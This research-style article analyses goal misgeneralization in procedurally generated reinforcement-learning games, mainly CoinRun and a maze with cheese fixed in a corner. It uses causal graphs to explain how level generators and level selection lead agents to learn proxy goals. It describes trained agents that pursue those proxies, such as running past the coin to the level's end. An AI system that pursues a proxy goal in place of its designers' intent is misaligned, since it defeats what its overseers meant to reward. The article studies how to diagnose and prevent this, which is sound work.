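# Causal graphs of proxy goals learned in procedurally generated reinforcement-learning environments

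## The recorded cases and how to read a causal graph

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, when it does what the designer wants. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that preceded a reward more likely. The designer decides what earns reward but does not write a goal into the agent. An agent can therefore collect plenty of reward in training while learning to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward.

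One of the first examples comes from CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game. The only reward comes from touching a coin, which lay at the far right end of every training level. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin elsewhere in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the trained agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end. Touching the coin is the true goal, the one rewarded in training. Reaching the end is a proxy goal, which requires nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in the training levels but not in others.

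The two may have gone together in training for several reasons. The program that builds the courses may put the coin at the end, the experimenters may have kept only courses of a certain kind, one goal may lie on the way to the other, or the agent's own habits may have produced the match. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, so it distinguishes between these explanations.

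### Levels, policies and agents

A level is one generated instance of a game, such as one CoinRun course or one maze. A program called a level generator builds each level from some settings and a random seed, which is a number that fixes all the program's random choices. Game designers call this procedural generation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, specifies that a given seed always yields the same level. Researchers can therefore train on some seeds and test on others, and they can always generate more levels for both.

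Whoever writes the generator decides what it varies and what it holds fixed. CoinRun's generator varies the obstacles and difficulty a great deal, but it always starts the agent at the far left and puts the coin at the far right.

An episode is one attempt at a level. In CoinRun, it ends when the agent touches the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is the pixels of the screen. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards.

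Each agent in the recorded cases has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to determine whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected, but the critic does not choose actions itself. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post that preceded the paper, points out that the actor can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as poor.

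### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent has misgeneralized its goal when, in levels unlike those it trained on, it still acts competently but earns little reward and appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. A CoinRun agent does this if it clears every pit and then runs past the coin. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible, as when it falls into the first pit.

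Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, where the designer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores well while behaving badly. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on a reward that may be exactly right.

The phrase "appears to pursue" needs some test behind it, and the paper supplies one. Take the path τ that the agent followed. One can ask how probable that path would be if it came from something seeking one of many possible goals R, averaged over the goals:

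p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the weight given to each goal in advance. One can also ask how probable the path would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions without regard to any goal:

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

If reward is low and the first probability exceeds the second on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that headed for the goal's old position after the goal had moved scored a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Random paths scored about 0.07, unless they happened to cross a memorized route.

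So the measure separates the two kinds of failure in a toy environment whose designers already knew the answer. In the video games, the sums are far too large to compute, and the proxy goals are hypotheses fitted to the agents' behavior. The paper acknowledges that a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to reach the wall or might simply be moving right.

According to the paper, goal misgeneralization can arise only if two conditions hold. The training levels must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves that fail in any new level. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the true goal in training but not in the test. Neither condition guarantees that the agent learns the proxy.

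*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the second condition precisely for each level. In a distinguishing level, some policies pursue the proxy goal at the expense of the true one. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. For example, if the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because a policy that seeks the corner earns the same reward as one that seeks the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the policy that seeks the corner earns less.

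Training only on non-distinguishing levels therefore never produces a signal against pursuing the proxy optimally, however many levels there are. The definition also includes a tolerance constant, C. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still come close to the best return under the true goal.

### The four cases

Langosco and colleagues built their four cases from games in Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games for testing how well agents generalize. By default, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The last column of the table shows whether the experimenters changed the game for training, for the test, or for both.

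| Case | True goal | Proxy goal | Training levels | Test levels | Side altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touch the coin | Reach the right-hand end, or keep moving right | Standard levels, coin at the right-hand end | Coin at a random reachable place | Test |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | Mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner | Standard mazes, cheese at a random place | Training |
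| Yellow line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Mazes with a yellow diagonal line at a random place | Mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, both at random places | Both |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Both |

In both CoinRun and the corner maze, an object stays in a fixed place during training and moves in the test, but the experimenters altered the test in CoinRun and the training in the maze. The CoinRun agent trained on the game as published, with the coin always at the rightmost end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also had to modify the game before the coin could appear anywhere else. The published maze game places the cheese at random, and Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the corner for training and used the original game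 as the test. To explain why object and place matched in training, we therefore have to look at the published generator for CoinRun and at the experimenters' change for the maze.

The entry "reach the line" in the third row needs a caveat. During training the rewarded object was both yellow and a line, and nothing in the reward settled which of the two counted. The paper calls the outcome goal misgeneralization on the condition that the designer had meant lines and not gems. (The forum post describes the same design with other objects, a yellow gem in training and a yellow star beside a red gem in the test; the table follows the paper.)

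In keys and chests, collecting keys was an imperfect proxy even in training. The agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key, so an agent that only gathered keys would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal more loosely, as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They adapted the game from an existing one, Heist, and set the ratio of keys to chests in both training and testing, which is why the table has "both".

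### Reading a causal graph

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain causal graphs with sailors and scurvy. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, and vitamin C prevents scurvy. A few more variables turn this into an example large enough for everything the games require:

```
length of voyage → fruit eaten → vitamin C → scurvy → sick bay ← broken bone
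length of voyage → worn sails
```

An arrow means direct influence. If you change the variable at its tail and hold the others fixed, the variable at its head may change. There is no arrow from fruit to scurvy because fruit affects scurvy only through vitamin C, which is a mediator, a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. If the cook boils the fruit until the vitamin is gone, eating it no longer protects anyone, even though fruit and health were reliably correlated before.

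The length of the voyage is a common cause of ragged sails and scurvy. On a long voyage the sails wear thin and the fruit runs out, so ragged sails and scurvy tend to occur on the same ships even though neither affects the other.

Suppose half the sailors in a fleet are on long voyages. On long voyages, 80% of ships have worn sails and 40% of sailors get scurvy. On short voyages, the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each kind of voyage, sails and scurvy are unrelated. A sailor whose ship has worn sails has an 80% chance of being on a long voyage, so his risk of scurvy is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. The same calculation gives 16% for a sailor whose ship has good sails, so worn sails are a useful sign of scurvy.

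Now suppose the admiral sets the variable instead of observing it, by having worn sails hung on every ship. The sails then carry no information about the voyage. A sailor's risk of scurvy is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the same as the overall rate in the fleet, and it would also be 25% if every ship had good sails. In causal notation, the observed risk is P(scurvy | worn sails) and the risk after setting the sails is P(scurvy | do(worn sails)).

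Setting a variable by hand is an intervention, and on the graph it cuts the arrows that normally run into that variable. The algebra matches the picture. Leave out the sick bay and broken bones, and the probability of any combination of the remaining variables is a product with one factor for each, conditional on its direct causes:

P(length) · P(fruit | length) · P(vitamin C | fruit) · P(scurvy | vitamin C) · P(sails | length)

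An intervention on the sails deletes the last factor and leaves the others unchanged. Deng and colleagues also describe a soft intervention, which changes the probabilities of a variable's values without fixing the value, as when the admiral re-rigs one ship in fifty. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels is similar.

The sick bay shows how selection can create a correlation. Suppose sailors break bones at the same rate regardless of scurvy or the length of the voyage, and the surgeon admits anyone with either complaint. The two complaints are independent across the fleet but correlated in the sick bay, where every patient without a broken bone has scurvy, while only a quarter of those with one do, the same rate as in the whole fleet. Looking only at the sick bay holds admission fixed, and holding a common effect fixed is enough to make its causes correlate.

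Selection can also make two variables positively correlated. If a clerk keeps only the records in which scurvy and fracture are both present or both absent, each perfectly predicts the other in those records. An experimenter who kept only the mazes where cheese and corner coincide would create the same kind of correlation between them.

### Where a correlation can come from

If two variables go together in some body of data, the possible sources are few:

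- One of them affects the other, directly or through a mediator, as fruit affects scurvy.
- They have a common cause, as worn sails and scurvy do.
- Someone, or some procedure, kept only cases that meet a condition on both.
- They coincided by chance, which is a serious worry with twenty levels and hardly one with 100,000.

Deng and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it comes from an unobserved common cause or from selection on a common effect. The word can mislead when applied to proxy goals, because some proxies, such as keys that open chests, do cause reward in training.

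A fixed habit of the agent can also act as a common cause, though less obviously, because what the agent does early in an episode and what it does later both depend on its policy. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives an example from a small grid world in which the agent eats food to restore its health and collects keys to open chests. In two of the layouts, the agent usually held a key by the time it reached the food, and a causal model fitted to the recorded episodes wrongly showed the keys as a cause of the gain in health. The correlation weakened once the agent had an incentive to spend its key on a chest and eat afterwards. Layout contributed as well as habit, since the food lay close to the key in one of the two layouts.

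### Facts about a level and events in an episode

The games have two kinds of variable that are easy to confuse. The generator sets level facts, such as the positions of the coin and the end wall and the number of keys at the start, before the agent's first move. Events, such as the agent touching the coin, reaching the wall or picking up a key, happen during an episode and depend on both the level and the policy. Reward counts as an event. Within an episode, arrows run from level facts to events and never back. The agent's behavior can influence level facts only between episodes, if the training procedure picks new levels based on how the agent did on the old ones.

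Confusing positions in a level with events in an episode can make two correct claims about CoinRun seem to conflict. One claim, about positions, is that the coin and the end of the level go together because the generator puts them in the same place, and that neither affects the other. The other, about events, is that moving right causes reward because that is how the agent gets to the coin. A graph with a single node for "the end" could represent neither claim properly.

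The corner maze also shows the difference between level facts and events. The cheese is always in the same corner of the maze during training, so its position is constant and can't correlate with anything. Reaching the corner and getting the cheese do correlate across episodes, because the agent does both when it finds its way and neither when it gets lost.

The distinction also explains how a reinforcement learner can be wrong about what causes reward, even though its actions are interventions. Deng and colleagues argue that an agent that learns from its own actions does learn their effects, but that this is not enough to learn how other features of the situation affect the outcome. If the training environment always pairs the rewarded item with some irrelevant feature, the agent may come to rely on that feature. In CoinRun, the agent controls only its own movements. It cannot move the coin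 away from the end of a standard course, so it cannot test whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and claims that standard agents exploit any feature correlated with reward, whether or not the link is causal. That seems too strong for these games. The coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well in training, but the agent's behaviour followed one far more than the other, so something besides correlation determines which correlated features the agent uses.

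Langosco and colleagues describe their cases without a causal graph, and a search found no published graph of any of the four, though one may exist. The graphs in the following sections are therefore reconstructions from the published descriptions and code, and another reader might reasonably choose other variables. The most similar published diagram is the one Volodin and colleagues drew for their own grid world. Its nodes are things that change during an episode, such as health, the keys collected and whether a lamp is on. It has no node for the layout, so it cannot show that the food and key were close together, which was part of the reason the fitted model went wrong.

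## CoinRun: the level generator puts the coin at the end

### How the generator builds a level

CoinRun's generator starts each level by drawing a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. The resulting levels vary enough that an optimal agent needs anywhere from 50 to 500 time steps to finish one.

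Langosco and colleagues used a later version of CoinRun from the Procgen suite. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the suite, the generators usually place objects uniformly at random among the valid locations. CoinRun's coin is an exception. The generator varies the platform sections, crates, obstacles and artwork but keeps the coin at the far right.

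A platform game doesn't have to put the coin at the end of the level. The paper that introduced CoinRun also describes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, whose generator scatters several coins at random across the platforms. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so running to the right-hand end would be a poor substitute for collecting coins.

Langosco and colleagues mention one more feature of their training levels, a wall at the right-hand end next to the coin. The graph of level facts then looks like this:

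```
seed → layout → end of the level → place of the coin
                end of the level → place of the end wall
```

"Layout" covers the level's difficulty, sections and obstacles. The end of the level is the point where the last section stops, and it is a common cause of the coin's position and the wall's position. The seed affects the coin's position only through the end of the level.

None of these papers includes the graph or gives the order in which the program places the coin and the wall. The order can't be inferred from finished levels, but it can be checked in the code of the original game, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published.

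### Running past the coin

Touching the coin earns a reward of 10. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* replicated this result with the coin in the middle of the level. In the accompanying recordings, *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges monsters, reaches the end and earns nothing, and the episode continues until the time limit. The agent had not encountered this in training, where reaching the end meant touching the coin and ending the episode.

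An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, such as a coin on the ground in a narrow passage. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see the coin. Their trained agent missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The agent therefore does not ignore the coin completely, although Langosco and colleagues elsewhere describe it as generally ignoring the coin.

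*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar comparison. An agent trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A scripted agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%.

The gap of under four percentage points is hard to interpret. The scripted agent does not react to obstacles, so it presumably dies in places where the trained agent survives. The trained agent then passes more coins and should hit more of them by accident. But random jumping may carry the scripted agent to coins on ledges that an efficient runner passes underneath. The invisible coin is a better baseline because it comes closer to changing only whether the agent can see the coin.

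Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should always measure a baseline on the same levels and with the same evaluation code as the agent. On standard easy-mode CoinRun levels, random button presses earned an average reward of 3.28 per episode. Since the coin is worth 10, random play reached it in about a third of episodes.

An agent's score also depends on how it picks its actions in the test. Keshari's trained agents averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions according to their policy's probabilities. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 3.57, which was indistinguishable from random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, against 200 million for the agent of Langosco and colleagues, so their scores can't be applied to that agent. Its results still need a baseline. A 59% success rate with moved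 coins is weak evidence that the agent even partly understands the task, because a script with no representation of the task scores nearly as well.

### What happens within an episode

The second graph shows events during an episode, together with the level facts that affect them:

```
policy → route ← layout
layout → reached the end ← route
layout → place of the coin → touched the coin ← route
touched the coin → reward
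```

The agent's route depends on its policy and on the obstacles in its way. In a training level, an agent that falls into a pit neither reaches the end nor touches the coin, while one that gets through does both at almost the same moment. The two events therefore correlate perfectly across training episodes, although only touching the coin leads to reward. The agent cannot separate them by its own actions, because any route that leads to one also leads to the other.

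The graph omits one possible arrow, from the coin's position to the agent's route. The arrow exists if moving the coin changes the route, as it would for an agent that seeks the coin but not for one that only runs to the end of the level. The training levels cannot show whether the arrow exists, because the coin's position never varies independently of the layout. The invisible-coin comparison can, and its result suggests that the arrow exists but is weak. In the original version of the game, the agent sees only the area around it, so during training the coin could affect its route only over the last stretch, when the coin and the end of the level came into view together.

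Another arrow runs from touching the coin to reaching the end of the level, because touching the coin ends the episode. An agent that touches a coin halfway through a level never reaches the end. This makes no difference in training, where the coin is at the end. In the test, an episode with the coin elsewhere can include one of these events but not both, so their correlation changes from perfectly positive to negative. Counting how often the agent reaches the end would then understate its tendency to run there. Langosco and colleagues instead count the episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end.

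*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the CoinRun result as a case of causal confusion, in which a model comes to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a remedy that works in some other cases but would fail in this one. The remedy is for programs that learn to copy an expert's actions and go wrong because part of their input misleads them. It trains policies for many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then chooses among the hypotheses by running the policies or asking the expert what to do. Within tens of episodes, it performed almost as well as a program trained without the misleading input.

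In standard CoinRun levels, a policy that seeks the end of the level earns as much reward as one that seeks the coin, so we cannot tell which one is wrong by running them. Asking an expert would not help either, unless the questions included situations where the coin was away from the end.

### Why more seeds do not help

Let R(π, s) be the return that policy π earns in the level built from seed s. Let R′(π, s) be the return it would earn if the game paid for reaching the end, meaning the spot where the coin normally lies. The generator puts the coin at that spot for every seed, so

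R(π, s) = R′(π, s) for every policy π and every seed s.

The averages over any set of seeds are then also equal, whether the set contains 500 seeds or all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) that the original game accepts. Every standard level is therefore non-distinguishing, and adding more of them never rewards the agent more for preferring the coin.

Training on more levels does help with everything the generator varies. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, with 100 training levels, agents using the stronger of two networks solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, they solved 98% of both. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, probably well past the point where more would make the agent more skilful.

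A small example shows which goals varied levels can rule out. An agent plays three levels that are 20, 35 and 50 squares long, and it always runs to the end and never dies. The table gives its return with the coins at the end and with the coins in random places.

| Length of level | Coin in the standard level | Return for running to the end | Coin after random placement | Return for running to the end |
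|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 squares | Square 20 | 10 | Square 12, on a ledge | 0 |
| 35 squares | Square 35 | 10 | Square 30, on the ground in a narrow passage | 10 |
| 50 squares | Square 50 | 10 | Square 9, on a ledge | 0 |

An agent that seeks the coin earns 10 in all six cases. The standard levels cannot distinguish the two agents, but they do rule out cruder rules. For example, an agent that had learned to walk 20 squares and stop would earn 10 in the first level and nothing in the other two. When the coin is placed randomly, running to the end earns an average of only 3.3. The middle level still does not distinguish the agents, because the runner cannot avoid touching the coin. Levels like that one probably help explain why the scripted agent got more than half of the coins.

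Even when the coin is placed at random, its position depends on the level's length, because a longer level has room for more distant coins. If the coin is equally likely to be anywhere between the start and the end, the correlation between its position and the position of the end is about 0.5 across these three lengths, compared with 1 in the standard levels. Random placement is a soft intervention, as in the sailors' example, because it weakens the arrow from layout to coin without removing it. The important change for training is that the coin and the end are now usually in different places within the same level.

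The graph also suggests that standard remedies for overfitting give an agent no evidence for choosing the coin, though they might still influence which of the two goals it learns. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels with several such remedies. They penalized large network weights, switched off random parts of the network, covered parts of the picture with coloured rectangles, and replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. Each remedy improved results on new levels from the same generator, but none changes where the coin lies. Even the random actions intervene only on the route, which affects both events.

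Harder levels do not provide that evidence either. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trains agents on 500 CoinRun levels, tests them on more difficult ones, and estimates a causal structure for the game as matrices. Its method captures newly appearing enemies that competing methods miss. However, raising the difficulty changes the layout but leaves the coin at the end of the level, so an agent that runs to the end could do perfectly well in this test.

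### Two graphs that fit the same levels

In the first graph of this section, the end of the level determines the place of the coin. One might instead suppose that the layout determines the two separately:

```
The end causes the coin's place:   layout → end of the level → place of the coin
Both have a common cause:          end of the level ← layout → place of the coin
```

Ordinary levels could show which graph is right if the placement rules were slightly random. Suppose the generator added zero to three extra squares, at random, after the last platform. Across many levels with identical platforms, the coin would then shift with the end of the level under the first graph but not under the second.

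The rule described in the papers allows no such variation. Levels with the same layout have the same end and the same coin position, so comparing them can't distinguish the two graphs. Any set of levels that fits one graph, however large, also fits the other. For the same reason, the levels can't show whether the program places the coin or the wall first.

Moving the end of the level while leaving the platforms alone would show which graph describes the generator. The coin would move with the end under the first graph and stay where it was under the second. Moving the coin would not help, because the coin does not affect the end in either graph. Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin, so their test provides evidence about the agent's goal but not about which graph is correct.

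The choice between the graphs matters little for preventing the failure. Under both, the designer has to break the fixed link between the coin and the end of the level, for example by placing the coin at a random position in some training levels.

### A published graph with a similar shape

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *DSAP* (2026), draw a graph in which a hidden common cause links the state of the world to the goal. They study agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as a robot arm with instructions to lift a block. A hidden variable z, such as the shape of the block, affects both the state s and the goal state g. The goal in turn affects the agent's action a:

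```
s ← z → g → a
```

This is a backdoor path, a connection between the state s and the action a that begins with an arrow into s. It makes s and a correlate for reasons other than the effect of s on a. If the block is a cube in training and a sphere in the test, the agent may have learned to rely on a correlation that no longer holds.

When z is observable, there is a standard correction called backdoor adjustment. It looks at the relation between s and a separately for each value of z and then averages the results, using the overall frequency of each value:

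P(a | do(s)) = Σ_z P(a | s, z) · P(z)

The same calculation, with voyage length as z, gave the 25% risk of scurvy after the admiral hung worn sails on every ship.

Because z is hidden, Wang and colleagues substitute a learned causal graph, G, of how the environment changes from one step to the next. They fit G to recorded steps, with a penalty that favours graphs with few arrows. A network then uses G to reduce the state to the parts that matter, and the policy receives the reduced state, G and the goal. They replace the sum over z with an average over several sampled graphs.

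The method did well in simulated robot tasks. It succeeded 96.9% of the time when the robot arm had to wipe a table with more friction than in training, compared with 81.6% for the best competing method. When the arm had to lift a sphere after training on cubes, the method succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 90.1%, but this lead is less certain because the standard deviations over ten runs were seven to nine points. Without the step that reduces the state, success fell to about 70% in both tasks.

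Wang and colleagues did not test the method on CoinRun. The end of a CoinRun level resembles z, since it affects both what the agent sees and where the agent has to go to win. However, the robot tasks give z a new value, such as a sphere instead of a cube, while in the CoinRun test the levels end where they always did and the experimenters change the rule that puts the coin there. Giving z new values in CoinRun would only mean using more seeds.

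The method also assumes that the agent receives the correct goal as an input. The CoinRun agent receives only pixels and has to learn from the rewards what to pursue, and it learns the wrong goal. Adding the coin's coordinates to its input would not be enough to fix this, because in the training levels it could ignore them and run right without losing any reward.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the state divides into separate variables, which they name as the method's key limitation. Even if someone extracted the positions of the coin and the wall from CoinRun's pixels, the proof that the method finds the right graph would not apply. The proof requires faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only where the graph's missing arrows make them so. The coin's fixed placement breaks this condition, because the coin's position adds no information once the wall's position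 is known.

To see the effect on the fitted graph, let c be the position of the coin and w the position of the wall, each measured from its average over the training levels. Then c = w in every training level. Neither object moves during an episode, so the correct rule is that the coin's next position equals c. But

c_next = α·c + (1 − α)·w

fits the data equally well for any α between 0 and 1. The penalty on arrows does not help, because it adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and α + (1 − α) is always 1. The fitted graph might therefore show the wall's position as a cause of the coin's position one step later. Even a correct graph might not change the agent's behaviour. An agent that has simply learned to move right does not need to see the wall, so it would carry on as before if the method removed the wall from its input.

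## The maze: fixing the cheese in a corner or selecting levels where it is there

### The corner experiment

In Procgen's maze game, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese. The generator puts the cheese at a random spot, whereas CoinRun always puts its coin at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore tied the cheese to a location themselves by fixing it in the upper right corner during training, an idea suggested by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In the original game, where the cheese is placed randomly, the trained agent ignored it and went to the corner.

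The generator builds its walls with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell of a grid walled off from its neighbours. It goes through the walls in random order and removes each one unless the cells on either side are already connected. In the finished maze, exactly one route without backtracking connects any two cells. The mouse can therefore reach every cell, so moving the cheese to the corner never makes a maze unsolvable.

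In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco grouped this case with CoinRun, as one where the agent replaces the reward with a simple movement rule such as "move right". The later paper calls the corner a location proxy, which seems the better description because the mouse has to navigate the maze to reach the corner. If it only moved up and right, it would soon get stuck in a dead end.

### Setting the cheese's place or selecting levels

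A designer can produce such training levels in two ways. One is to set the cheese's place by hand, which is an intervention. The other is to run the original generator many times and discard every level whose cheese lies elsewhere, which is selection. The graphs of the two methods are again reconstructions:

```
Setting:     designer → place of the cheese        walls

Selecting:   walls ⇢ place of the cheese → level kept
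```

The dotted arrow exists only if the walls affect where the generator puts the cheese. Fixing the cheese in a corner removes that arrow, while selecting levels where it is already there leaves the arrow in place. The graphs omit the seed, on the assumption that it supplies separate random numbers for the walls and the cheese.

The published descriptions support the reading that the cheese was placed in the corner, not that levels were selected because it was there. Langosco and colleagues write that they modified the original environment so that the cheese is always in the corner, and the forum post also refers to a modified version of the game. Neither mentions discarding levels. The difference would be easy to see in the published code of the modified games, since placing the cheese would appear as a fixed position and selecting levels as a loop that rejects them until one has the cheese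 in the corner.

The two methods can produce different mazes. Suppose half of a generator's mazes are open, with few walls, and half are closed, with many. The cheese lands in the corner in 10% of the open mazes and 2% of the closed ones. Out of 1,000 levels, the designer would get:

| Method | Open mazes | Closed mazes | Share of open mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 500 | 500 | 50% |
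| Setting the cheese in the corner | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Selecting levels with the cheese in the corner | 50 | 10 | 83% |

In the notation of the sailors' example, P(open | do(cheese in corner)) is 50%, while P(open | cheese in corner) is 0.05/0.06, or about 83%.

Selecting levels where the cheese is already in the corner changes the walls as well as the cheese's position. Across the training and test levels combined, mazes with the cheese in the corner are more often open than other mazes, a second correlation that nobody intended. An agent that did badly in the test might be looking for the corner, or it might have had too little practice in closed mazes.

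If the generator placed the cheese independently of the walls, the two methods would give the same mix of mazes. For example, if the cheese had a 6% chance of being in the corner in both open and closed mazes, selecting would keep 30 of each. The methods also give the same mix if the generator places the cheese first and builds the walls to suit it, as long as the designer sets the cheese's position before the walls are built.

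*From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests whether AI models can solve mazes from pictures, describes a generator of roughly this kind. The generator puts the start and the goal on opposite edges, then adds walls one at a time, checking after each that a route remains, so the goal's position affects where the walls go. Moving the goal after the walls are placed might leave it walled off.

In Procgen's maze game, the two methods could produce different mixes of maze sizes. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, sizes range uniformly from 3×3 to 25×25. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell of an n×n maze, the chance that it is in the upper right corner is 1/n², which is 11% in the smallest mazes and 0.16% in the largest.

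Under these assumptions, a designer who selected levels would keep about 1.5% of them, and would need to generate about 6.5 million to get 100,000. Around 60% of the selected mazes would be 5×5 or smaller, compared with 13% in the original game. An agent trained on them might well get lost in a large maze, which would be a capability failure. The agent of Langosco and colleagues found its way to the corner in the original game's mazes. This is weak evidence, but it also fits fixing the cheese in the corner slightly better than selecting levels where it is there.

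Some published generators fix the goal's position by default. The generator in *AMaze* (2024) always puts the final cell diagonally opposite the start, which the paper calls an arbitrary constraint. If the start is the same in every level, the goal is too, so an agent could learn to head for the opposite corner even if no designer modified or filtered the levels.

### Why "confounding" is the wrong word

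It is tempting to say that the corner is confounded with the cheese. Confounding means that two variables vary together because they have a common cause. But the cheese's place does not vary in the training levels. Let c be the distance from the cheese to the corner, and let X be any other fact about the level. Since c = 0 in every training level,

Cov(X, c) = E(X·c) − E(X)·E(c) = 0 − 0 = 0.

A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here the covariance and the standard deviation of c are both zero, so the correlation is undefined and c has no variation for a common cause to explain.

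One could object that the result depends on where we measure from. If we measure from the lower left of the maze, both the upper right corner and the cheese are farther away in a larger maze. Maze size would then be a common cause of both positions, much as the end of the level is in CoinRun.

However, the failure also occurs when the size is fixed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a rebuilt version of the game in which the agent sees a 15-by-15 grid and the corner is at the top left. It uses one level generator that always puts the cheese in that corner, so neither the corner nor the cheese moves between levels, and another that puts the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained only on levels from the first generator, with ordinary random sampling, still learned to go to the corner.

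The match between proxy and true goal lies in what happens during an episode:

```
policy → route ← walls
reached the corner ← route → reached the cheese ← place of the cheese
reached the cheese → reward
```

Reaching the corner and reaching the cheese correlate only while the mouse still gets lost in some episodes. Once it reaches both in every episode, their correlation is undefined, but the mouse may still be pursuing the corner.

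Backdoor adjustment is the wrong remedy here, even though the route affects both events and so might be called a confounder. Among training episodes with the same maze and route, the mouse always reached both the corner and the cheese or neither, so there is nothing to compare.

Langosco and colleagues use a better term, underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the training data equally well. In the corner maze, the rewards are consistent with seeking either the corner or the cheese. The definition of a non-distinguishing level describes the same problem without mentioning correlation, and it applies to a single maze.

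Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but there are exceptions. In a Kruskal maze, the cheese may lie on the only route from the mouse to the corner, so a mouse that heads straight for the corner also reaches the cheese as quickly as possible. If the generator allows levels where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, every policy earns zero reward in those levels, so every policy is optimal for the true goal, including those that seek the corner.

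### What reweighting can repair

If a designer has already selected the levels, weighting them differently in training can partly remove the correlation that the selection created. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to image classifiers in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*. They warn that researchers who confuse a correlation created by selection with one created by a common cause may adjust for the wrong variable and add bias.

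One of their examples uses pictures of handwritten digits, in which 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. Their correction weights each picture by 1/P(C | S), where C stands for the features that identify the digit and S for the colour, so rare combinations such as green zeros get more weight.

The same approach would restore the balance of open and closed mazes. The designer kept 10% of the open mazes and 2% of the closed ones, so an open maze gets a weight of 1/0.10 = 10 and a closed one a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The 50 open mazes then count as 500, and so do the 10 closed ones.

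Reweighting the selected mazes cannot remove the correlation between cheese and corner, because every one of them has the cheese in the corner. In the digit data, the correction works by giving extra weight to the few green zeros, but there are no mazes with the cheese elsewhere to treat the same way. Reweighting would therefore produce the same mix of levels as placing the cheese in the corner by hand, and the agent could still learn to seek the corner.

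### A fixed list of seeds

Researchers also select levels when they train on a fixed list of seeds, even if they never look at the levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* recommends 500 training levels for testing generalization, or 200 in the easy version of the games. *DRED* (2024) follows the recommendation to use 200.

If nobody looks at the levels before choosing the seeds, the chosen levels can differ from the generator's full output only by chance. Among n levels, two unrelated variables typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.22 for 20 levels, 0.07 for 200, and 0.003 for the 100,000 that Langosco and colleagues used by default.

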